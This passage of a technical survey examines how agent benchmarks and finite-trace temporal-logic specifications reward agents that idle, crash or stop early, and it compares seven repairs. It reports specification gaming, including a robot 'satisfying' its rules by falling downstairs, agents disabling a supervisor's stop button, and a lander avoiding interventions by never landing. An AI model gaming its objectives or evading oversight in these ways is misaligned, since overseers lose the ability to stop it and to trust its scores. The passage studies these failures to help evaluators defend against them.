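Later work has started to measure how often an agent passes by doing nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) put an empty run through τ-bench's published scorer, which passed it on 5 of 115 retail tasks, or about 4 percent. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks across several services, reports the score of an agent that sends one fixed, uninformative reply and calls no tools. That agent passed none of 397 tasks. Evaluators can easily run this check on any benchmark, and a score shows little about an agent unless it is higher than the idle agent's score.

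Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, built the requirement to finish into the safety score itself. Their benchmark has 375 office tasks on web applications, with 3,057 policies attached, such as asking the user before deleting a record. Each task t has a completion flag C_t, which is 1 if the agent finished the task and 0 otherwise. The score, called Completion under Policy, is the average over all T tasks of

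C_t · [1 if the agent violated no policy in task t, otherwise 0]

An agent that stops immediately violates nothing but scores zero on any task that requires a change. Across three agents, the average completion rate was 24.3 percent, and the average rate of completion under policy was 15.0 percent. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Agent | Completed | Completed without a violation | Share of completions without a violation |
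|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | about 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager would look like the safest agent if the evaluator reported only the share of completed tasks that had no policy violations. Levy and colleagues attribute the small gap between its overall and violation-free completion rates to the agent seldom getting far enough for the policies to apply. It still had elevated violation rates on consent and on sticking to instructions. It ranks last on violation-free completions as a share of all tasks, and also on completion rate.

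Completion under Policy is only as reliable as its completion flag. If the flag required only an unchanged database, as on the impossible tasks in τ-bench, an idle agent would get full marks for both completion and compliance. The delivery robot's specification has the same gap, because a robot that falls before any request has no delivery to complete. *AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses this by testing agents on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act on one task and decline the other, so an agent that always declines can be right on only one task in each pair.

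The more often agents fail without breaking a rule, the more failures a safety score leaves out. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports results for tasks in customer-management software. In 2,640 trials on tasks with at least one prohibition, agents respected every prohibition 91.2 percent of the time but met the full requirements only 66.8 percent of the time. In 644 trials, almost three quarters of the failures, the agent broke no prohibition, so a report with only the first figure would count them as successes.

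On some safety tests, an agent can look safe just by failing at the task. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful requests and treats a low rate of completed harm as good. An agent can get a low rate by refusing or by trying and failing, so the score is a reasonable measure of harm done but doesn't show whether the agent was unwilling or unable to carry out the request.

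### Would an audit for idle clauses notice?

For temporal logic specifications, an evaluator could report whether each part of the formula made any difference to the successful runs. Bacchiani proposed such an audit in September 2026. For one part ψ of a formula φ, it works as follows:

1. Replace ψ by "true" or "false", whichever makes φ harder to satisfy. Call the result the strengthened formula.
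2. Take the policy's runs that satisfy φ.
3. Find the share of these runs that violate the strengthened formula. In those runs, ψ was needed.
4. Subtract this share from 1.

With τ as the trace of a run, the result is the vacuity score of the policy π:

V_ψ(π) = 1 − P(τ violates the strengthened formula | τ satisfies φ)

A score of 1 means that ψ made no difference in any successful run, and 0 means that it was needed in all of them. The score is undefined if the policy never succeeds. Since the environment may leave an agent no choice, Bacchiani also computes a floor, the lowest vacuity score that any policy can reach while satisfying φ with probability at least η.

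In the frozen-lake example, where one square triggers a duty to visit a reset square, the floor was 0. An agent could take on the duty and fulfil it without losing any reward. Bacchiani trained 50 agents under each of three rewards and compared each agent's vacuity score with the average for other agents that did equally well:

| Reward | Average difference in vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
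| Only at the end, for a satisfying trace | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| The same, plus a bonus for progress toward satisfaction | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |
| The task's own reward, without the formula | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |

Agents rewarded at the end avoided the duty more than comparable agents did, and those given the progress bonus took it on more. The bonus doesn't change which policies are best, so it must have changed which of the equally good policies the agents found. The reward at the end is also the one that makes falling before the first request the delivery robot's best policy.

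In Taxi, all 15 agents (five per reward) avoided the maintenance warning, so the clause about responding to it had a vacuity score of 1 for every agent, regardless of the reward.

A designer could test a clause more directly by weakening it, retraining, and checking whether the behavior changes, but Bacchiani proves that this test can fail. A policy that satisfies the original formula with probability 1 also satisfies the weaker one with probability 1, so it is optimal for both. The robot in the stairwell is an extreme case. Falling before the first request satisfies G ¬hazard with or without the delivery clause, so an agent trained on either formula may end up at the bottom of the stairs. Finding no difference between the two agents would not show that the delivery clause was harmless or useless.

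To see how common the problem is, Bacchiani checked 173 published specifications, 149 from *DeepLTL* and 24 from *Reward Machines*, without training agents on them. They contain 4,526 places where part of a formula could be altered. In 3,482 of these, the alteration coincided with one made elsewhere, and 1,297 were "root-necessary", meaning the whole formula cannot do without that part. Some places had more than one problem, and only 631 passed every check on the formula alone. A comparison between two incompatible goals did work. Agents were told either to visit the triggering square or to avoid it, and they learned the assigned goal in all 50 runs of each kind.

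None of these results concerns early termination, because every episode had a fixed length. One environment tests the reverse, whether agents act to keep their runs going. A supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal, and a button disables the supervisor's control. With the task's own reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button, but none did when the rewards came from a formula that forbids pressing it.

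We can still work out the vacuity score by hand for the delivery robot. Suppose the robot falls before any request, giving the trace { }, { }, and let ψ be *delivered* in G(request → F delivered). Replacing ψ with "false" gives G(request → F false), which requires that no request ever come. The trace satisfies this formula too, so the vacuity score is 1. The score correctly shows that the delivery clause had no effect on whether the trace passed, but a robot that stood ready all day and received no requests would get the same score. The score does not depend on how long the trace is or why it ended.

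Whether the floor distinguishes these two robots depends on η. Suppose 20 requests are certain to come and the robot answers each with probability 0.95. With η at 1, only policies that leave before the first request qualify, so the floor is 1 and the audit would attribute the idle clause to the environment. With η at 0.9, a robot that leaves after its first delivery also qualifies, and its vacuity score is 0. The audit would then find that the first robot had a choice, but only by comparing it with another robot that leaves early. The careful robot that works all day satisfies the specification 36 percent of the time, so it would qualify only if η were that low.

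The vacuity score is misleading for a bare "always". In G ¬hazard, replacing the body ψ = ¬hazard with "false" gives G false, which no trace satisfies. Every successful run therefore violates the strengthened formula and gets a vacuity score of 0, even if it has only one step. A robot that switches itself off at once gets the same score as one that avoids hazards for a thousand steps. Bacchiani treats root-necessary parts such as this one as sanity checks rather than ordinary evidence. This prevents the 0 from being taken as proof of careful driving, but it doesn't show that the run was short.

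The audit also fails to detect a robot that stops partway through its duties. If the robot answers one request and then drives into the stairwell, the run would not satisfy the formula without *delivered*, so its vacuity score is 0. That score makes the delivery clause appear fully exercised, although 19 of the day's 20 customers never had a chance to ask for anything.

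## Which repairs work, and what does each cost?

An audit for idle clauses can reveal that a robot met its specification by falling down the stairs, but the fall still earns the reward. To stop rewarding the fall, a designer has to change the formula, the labels, the reward or the simulator. This section compares seven such repairs on four runs of the delivery robot. Each run is limited to 100 steps, and people ask for a parcel only when the robot passes them.

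- Crash at once: the robot drives into the unlabeled stairwell on its second step. The trace is { }, { }.
- Idle: the robot waits in an empty corner until the time limit. The trace is 100 empty label sets.
- Crash after a request: the trace is { }, {request}, { }.
- Deliver and stop: the robot delivers, drives to its dock and switches itself off. The trace is { }, {request}, { }, {delivered}, {dock}.

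| Repair | Crash at once | Idle | Crash after a request | Deliver and stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: G ¬hazard ∧ G(request → F delivered) | T | T | F | T |
| 1. Add the goal F delivered | F | F | F | T |
| 2. Require at least 100 steps | F | T | F | F |
| 3. Allow only approved endings | F | T | F | T |
| 4. Count a crash as a violation | F | T | F | T |
| 5. After a crash, add a request that nobody meets | F | T | F | T |
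| 6. Keep every run going for 100 steps | T | T | F | T |
| 7. Report undecided runs separately | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| For comparison: the strong view | F | F | F | F |

Experiments are relevant to repairs 1, 4 and 6, but none of them measured how often a trained agent ended its run to satisfy a formula. For temporal specifications, only arguments seem to support repairs 2, 3, 5 and 7.

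### Adding a goal or a minimum length

Repair 1 gives the robot something it must do whether or not anyone asks:

G ¬hazard ∧ G(request → F delivered) ∧ F delivered

It is the only one of the seven that rejects idling but still accepts the robot that delivers and stops. However, it blocks the fall only until the first delivery. In the earlier example of a day with 20 requests, the careful robot can still raise its chance of satisfying the specification from 36 to 95 percent by leaving at that point.

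A designer can require more deliveries by nesting the goal, as in F(delivered ∧ X F delivered), which requires two. If the robot leaves early, its best chance of meeting the specification falls to 60 percent when 10 deliveries are required. Requiring 20 lowers it to 36 percent, which removes the advantage of leaving early. But a robot that must make 20 deliveries fails on any day with only 19 customers, unless it hands a parcel to somebody who did not ask for one. Even when only one delivery is required, the robot fails if no customers come, although it stood ready to serve them.

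*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* gives a rough measurement of this repair. Besides the Decision Transformer described earlier, the paper tests a Trajectory Transformer, which models whole sequences of states, actions and rewards. Without a formula, this model reached a goal in 1.8 percent of runs and hit a bomb in 64.7 percent. With G ¬bomb, the best setting had a goal rate of 2.7 percent and a bomb rate of 47.0 percent. With F goal added, the best setting had a goal rate of 4.7 percent, but the bomb rate was back up to 65.0 percent. The added clause may not be the whole reason for these changes, because the two settings also gave the formula different weights in training (0.8 and 0.1).

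Repair 2 puts 99 strong next operators in front of "true", which requires at least 100 label sets:

X X … X true

Weak next would not work, because WX true holds on every trace. If the minimum length is shorter than the time limit, the requirement only postpones the fall. With a minimum of 100 steps and a limit of 200, the robot could idle until the hundredth step and then drive into the stairwell. Setting the minimum equal to the limit, as in the table, prevents this but also fails the robot that delivers and then switches itself off. The monitor also has to count steps, which can give it about 100 times as many states, and the agent needs the count in its observations to know when it may end the episode.

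### Deciding which endings count

Repair 3 adds two propositions. *Done* marks a proper switch-off, and *timeout* marks the time limit:

G(Last → done ∨ timeout)

Last is true only at the last step, so the formula checks only how the run ended. The label *timeout* can come from the truncation flag that current simulators return. An ending the designer didn't anticipate has neither label and fails, so this repair works for the forgotten stairwell. However, the formula also rejects every legitimate ending missing from the list, such as a person pressing the emergency button.

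How well the repair works depends on the rule that sets *done*. If switching off at the dock sets it, a robot that starts there can switch itself off on the first step and satisfy the whole specification. The designer could instead let only a person or a shift clock set *done*, but the robot can still idle until the time limit.

A marker that records only that the run has ended is a weaker repair, because every complete trace gets the same marker whether it ended well or badly. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* treats any trace without an end marker as incomplete and as not satisfying the constraints.

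In repair 4, the designer lists bad endings instead of good ones. The designer labels the stairwell *crash* and adds G ¬crash, or has the training code penalize runs that end there. An ending missing from this list passes, whereas it would fail under repair 3. The label also has to reach the monitor, and it doesn't if the code reads only the state the agent is leaving.

A fixed penalty may be too small for a long task, as the earlier calculations with a cost per step showed. Charging the crash for all the remaining steps avoids this. Suppose no step can earn less than −c, with any penalty for a violation included, and the robot crashes with k steps left. Continuing would have earned at least −ck, so a charge of ck makes the crash no better than the worst way of continuing. With discount factor γ, the charge is

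c(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) = c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

For c = 1, γ = 0.99 and 98 steps left, this penalty is about 63. The code must also withhold any final reward for a satisfying trace, or crashing could still give a higher return. The robot can still idle. It also receives the same penalty whether it slips by accident or drives in on purpose, so it may learn to avoid every route past the stairs.

Large penalties at the end can also be hard to learn from. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), a team of agents has to collect data and then move to assigned end positions. The researchers compared three treatments of teams that failed to do so, with 30 training runs for each, and counted the steps needed to complete the task:

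| Treatment of failure | Steps at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Lagrangian penalty (its weight is adjusted during training) | 18.1 |
| No penalty | 27.8 |
| Large fixed penalty | 105.8 |

The large penalty did much worse than no penalty. The agents failed by not finishing, so the result shows how such a penalty affects learning, not whether it deters a deliberate crash. When Sun and colleagues ended each episode at the first violation, their agents saw only a small part of the environment, and the researchers had to add a learned context variable to make the policy work across different states.

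Some code uses a softer version of the repair, in which a violation raises the probability δ that the episode ends and multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this shrinks penalties along with rewards. Suppose a step earns 0.5 for the task and loses 2 for heavy power use, for a total of −1.5. If the robot also commits a violation with δ = 0.8, the total improves to −0.3. The paper's remedy is to make every reward term non-negative, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high use, so that a violation can only reduce the reward. The argument for this is algebraic. Because a robot that stands still uses little power, the remedy also rewards idling.

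*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves how strong this kind of incentive is in a model where violations reduce the chance that a run's later rewards still count. Adding a constant κ to every reward changes the objective by exactly κ times the probability that the run survives to a randomly chosen step. A designer who turns an effort f between 0 and 1 into a reward of 1 − f therefore adds a survival bonus, perhaps without noticing. An idle robot receives the full bonus unless failing to move counts as a violation.

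Repair 5 keeps the formula unchanged and extends the trace after a crash. Appending one label set, {request}, makes the delivery clause false, because a robot at the bottom of the stairs can never deliver. Appending {hazard} instead has the same result as labeling the stairwell *hazard*.

The appended label must contradict something the specification still requires. Appending an empty set doesn't violate G ¬hazard, and it doesn't fail a robot that owes no parcel. No label can falsify an extension-closed formula that is already true, so a robot that has docked once satisfies F dock however its run continues. The repair's drawback is that it invents a customer, whom the evaluator has to exclude from any count of real requests. The software could instead draw requests at their usual rate until the time limit, so that the robot fails only if a request would have arrived.

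### Fixing the length of the run

Repair 6 keeps the simulator running after the fall, and the monitor reads a label at every step until the limit. The agent can no longer choose when the trace ends, so it cannot exploit early termination.

Repair 6 may not help, because its effect depends on who controls the requests. In the table, the robot at the bottom of the stairs meets nobody, receives no requests and passes. Bacchiani's taxi did much the same in episodes of fixed length, where it avoided the maintenance warning. If customers telephoned their requests instead, the first crash, the idle run and the run that delivers and stops would all fail as soon as a call went unanswered.

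The repair also makes the policy depend on time. Bacchiani stores a separate value for each action, state and step, so with 100 steps the table is 100 times as large as one that ignores time. Much of the computation goes to robots that have already fallen, and many simulators cannot model what happens after a crash.

Some evidence suggests that agents can learn well when the simulation continues after a violation. On a simulated human with 90 muscles, a method from *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* produced a gait that looked as realistic as an established method's. It reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the established method. The two methods differ in many ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of continuing. One limit, which the paper proves, is that the survival probability can stay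 the same while the total amount of violation grows without bound, even with two states and two actions.

### Reporting undecided runs

For repair 7, the evaluator must test whether a run is undecided. Eisner and colleagues define the definitive prefix as the shortest beginning of a run on which the weak, neutral and strong views agree. A run is undecided if it has no definitive prefix, in which case the formula and its negation both hold weakly and neither holds strongly.

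Only a hazard can settle the robot's specification, so all four runs in the table are undecided. An evaluator who published results for decided runs alone would report nothing but failures. Adding the reason for each ending, together with the monitor's last verdict, makes the category useful:

| Run | Last verdict | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Crash at once | temporarily true | crash |
| Idle | temporarily true | time limit |
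| Crash after a request | temporarily false | crash |
| Deliver and stop | temporarily true | switched off |

This repair distinguishes all four runs. But the robot could still look busy by making one delivery before it falls, and a reader would have to notice how the run ended. The evaluator also gives up the single score that makes agents easy to rank. Training needs a number, so this repair doesn't affect what the agent learns until someone assigns one. If the developers drop undecided runs from training, they give the agent the same escape that Composer found with broken tool calls.

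The monitor's verdicts can also trigger new requirements. De Giacomo and colleagues define compensation constraints, which take effect when another constraint is permanently violated. For example, a robot that has entered a hazard might then have to return to its dock. Under the original specification, the robot has nothing left to gain after entering a hazard. If the designer rewards returning to the dock, the robot has a reason to stay out of the stairwell.

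### Why not judge every run by the strong view?

The strong view removes any benefit from stopping early and seems simpler than the seven repairs, but no finite run can strongly satisfy an "always" formula. The condition inside the "always" would also have to hold past the end of the trace, where no formula holds strongly. A careful robot and a reckless one therefore both have a satisfaction probability of zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer either.

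A designer can apply the strong view to crashed runs only. Eisner and colleagues define an operator for this, the dual of the reset operator described earlier:

φ trunc_s fall

Under ordinary evaluation, this holds if φ holds on the whole trace and, at every step labeled *fall*, the part of the trace before that step satisfies φ strongly. The robot's specification contains an "always", so any labeled fall makes the robot fail, as in repair 4. But if the specification is a single errand such as F dock, a robot that falls after docking still passes. The operator works only when the fall is labeled, so it doesn't help with a stairwell the designer forgot.

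### Requirements on every beginning of an endless run

LTLf+ takes another approach and uses finite-trace formulas to describe runs that never end. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, put one of four quantifiers in front of an LTLf formula Φ:

| Formula | An infinite trace satisfies it if Φ holds on |
|---|---|
| ∀Φ | every non-empty finite beginning |
| ∃Φ | at least one of them |
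| ∀∃Φ | infinitely many of them |
| ∃∀Φ | all but finitely many of them |

"And", "or" and "not" combine these into larger formulas. For the delivery robot, a designer could write

∀(G ¬hazard) ∧ ∀∃(G(request → F delivered))

No prefix of the run may contain a hazard, and infinitely many prefixes must have no undelivered requests. Putting ∀ in front of the delivery clause would be a mistake because it would require a delivery at the same step as each request, like the all-prefixes reading described earlier. LTLf+ can also express the patrol between two stations, which LTLf could not. The formula ∀∃(F(Last ∧ station1)) ∧ ∀∃(F(Last ∧ station2)) requires infinitely many prefixes to end at station 1 and infinitely many to end at station 2.

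The logic can express exactly the same properties as LTL, but software can build its monitors from ordinary finite automata. The construction turns every rejecting state into a trap for ∀Φ, so one bad beginning violates the formula, and every accepting state into a trap for ∃Φ, so one good beginning satisfies it. However, checking whether a formula can be satisfied is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take exponential memory, whereas polynomial memory is enough for LTL. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies the logic to Markov decision processes, again with infinite traces.

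A run that ends has only finitely many beginnings, so someone must first decide what follows the last step. If the software adds empty labels forever, LTLf+ gives the same verdicts as ordinary LTL with the same padding. A fall before any request satisfies the formula above, a fall with a parcel owed violates it, and a robot on patrol fails after any ending, even a proper switch-off. The designer could also require the *alive* proposition of Wells and colleagues to hold at the last step of every beginning, but that forbids all endings, good and bad. LTLf+ therefore needs repair 5 or something like it for an agent that can end its run.

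### When stopping is the right thing to do

Halting is a standard remedy in computer security, unlike the early endings discussed so far, which looked like faults or at best excuses. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protection mechanisms belong to this class.

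Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. The monitor has no information about future steps, and the program may stop at any moment, so the monitor must forbid any unacceptable beginning of a run, even if later steps would have made the run acceptable. Every beginning of an acceptable run must therefore be acceptable too. This is the prefix closure described earlier, and it is an advantage here because halting can never violate the property that the monitor enforces.

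One of Schneider's examples shows the limit of this. A rule says that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A seller who takes the money and stops has obeyed the rule. No monitor of this kind can guarantee the service, since that is not a safety property. (Monitors that can also insert or hold back actions can enforce some properties outside this class.)

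A deadline can help, depending on how it measures time. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set time for a resource. Halting the program satisfies the rule if time is measured in the program's own steps, because the count stops too, but not if it is measured in seconds. The robot's designer faces the same choice. If the rule allows at most 10 robot steps between a request and its delivery, the robot can satisfy it by switching off after nine, provided the evaluator excuses deadlines that have not yet passed. Switching off doesn't satisfy a limit of 10 minutes, as long as someone keeps timing after the robot has stopped.

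Schneider concedes that termination "might seem draconian" and asks why the monitor does not warn the program instead, so that it could try a different step. But some safety properties leave no acceptable step to try. A delivery robot at the top of a ramp with failing brakes may have none. Its designer would want it to stop at once, even if the parcel is undelivered, and would be right to count G ¬hazard as satisfied.

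The fall down the stairs differs from this in two ways. In Schneider's scheme an outside monitor halts the program, and it does so only when the next step is forbidden. The robot ends its own run, and no hazard was near. A designer can write the second condition into repair 3, with *stopped* for an emergency stop and *danger* for a warning from a sensor:

G(Last → done ∨ timeout ∨ (stopped ∧ danger))

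The robot could still drive toward a wet floor until the sensor responds, and it would then be allowed to stop. To prevent that, the designer would have to judge how the danger arose, which is impossible from a label on the last step alone. The delivery clause would also need an exception if stopping is meant to excuse an undelivered parcel.

A blanket penalty on ending is simpler but can be dangerous. Suppose a robot with failing brakes has a 90 percent chance of entering a hazard if it drives on. If the specification treats an emergency stop and a hazard as equal failures, the best policy is to drive on, because that succeeds one time in ten and stopping always fails. More generally, suppose a hazard carries a penalty of 1, a stop carries a penalty of s, and driving on safely earns nothing extra. The robot should then stop when the probability of a hazard exceeds s. With s = 0 it stops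 at any risk, and with s = 1 it never gains by stopping. No formula determines s, so the designer has to decide how much risk the robot should accept before it stops.

An agent may also respond to such a penalty by avoiding the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tested this with a simulated lander and a supervisor who pressed an emergency stop whenever the lander came down too fast near the ground. RLIF, an existing method that trains an agent only to avoid interventions, produced a lander that avoided the stops by never approaching the ground.

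The paper attributes the failure to the number of policies that the supervisor would never stop. If the supervisor stopped every move that an expert would not make, only the expert's policy would never be stopped. A supervisor who stops only fast descents allows many policies, and RLIF does not favor the ones that land. The paper's own method favors policies close to the agent's starting policy, and it landed successfully. But that starting policy must already contain something useful about the task, and a robot learning only from a formula has no such policy.
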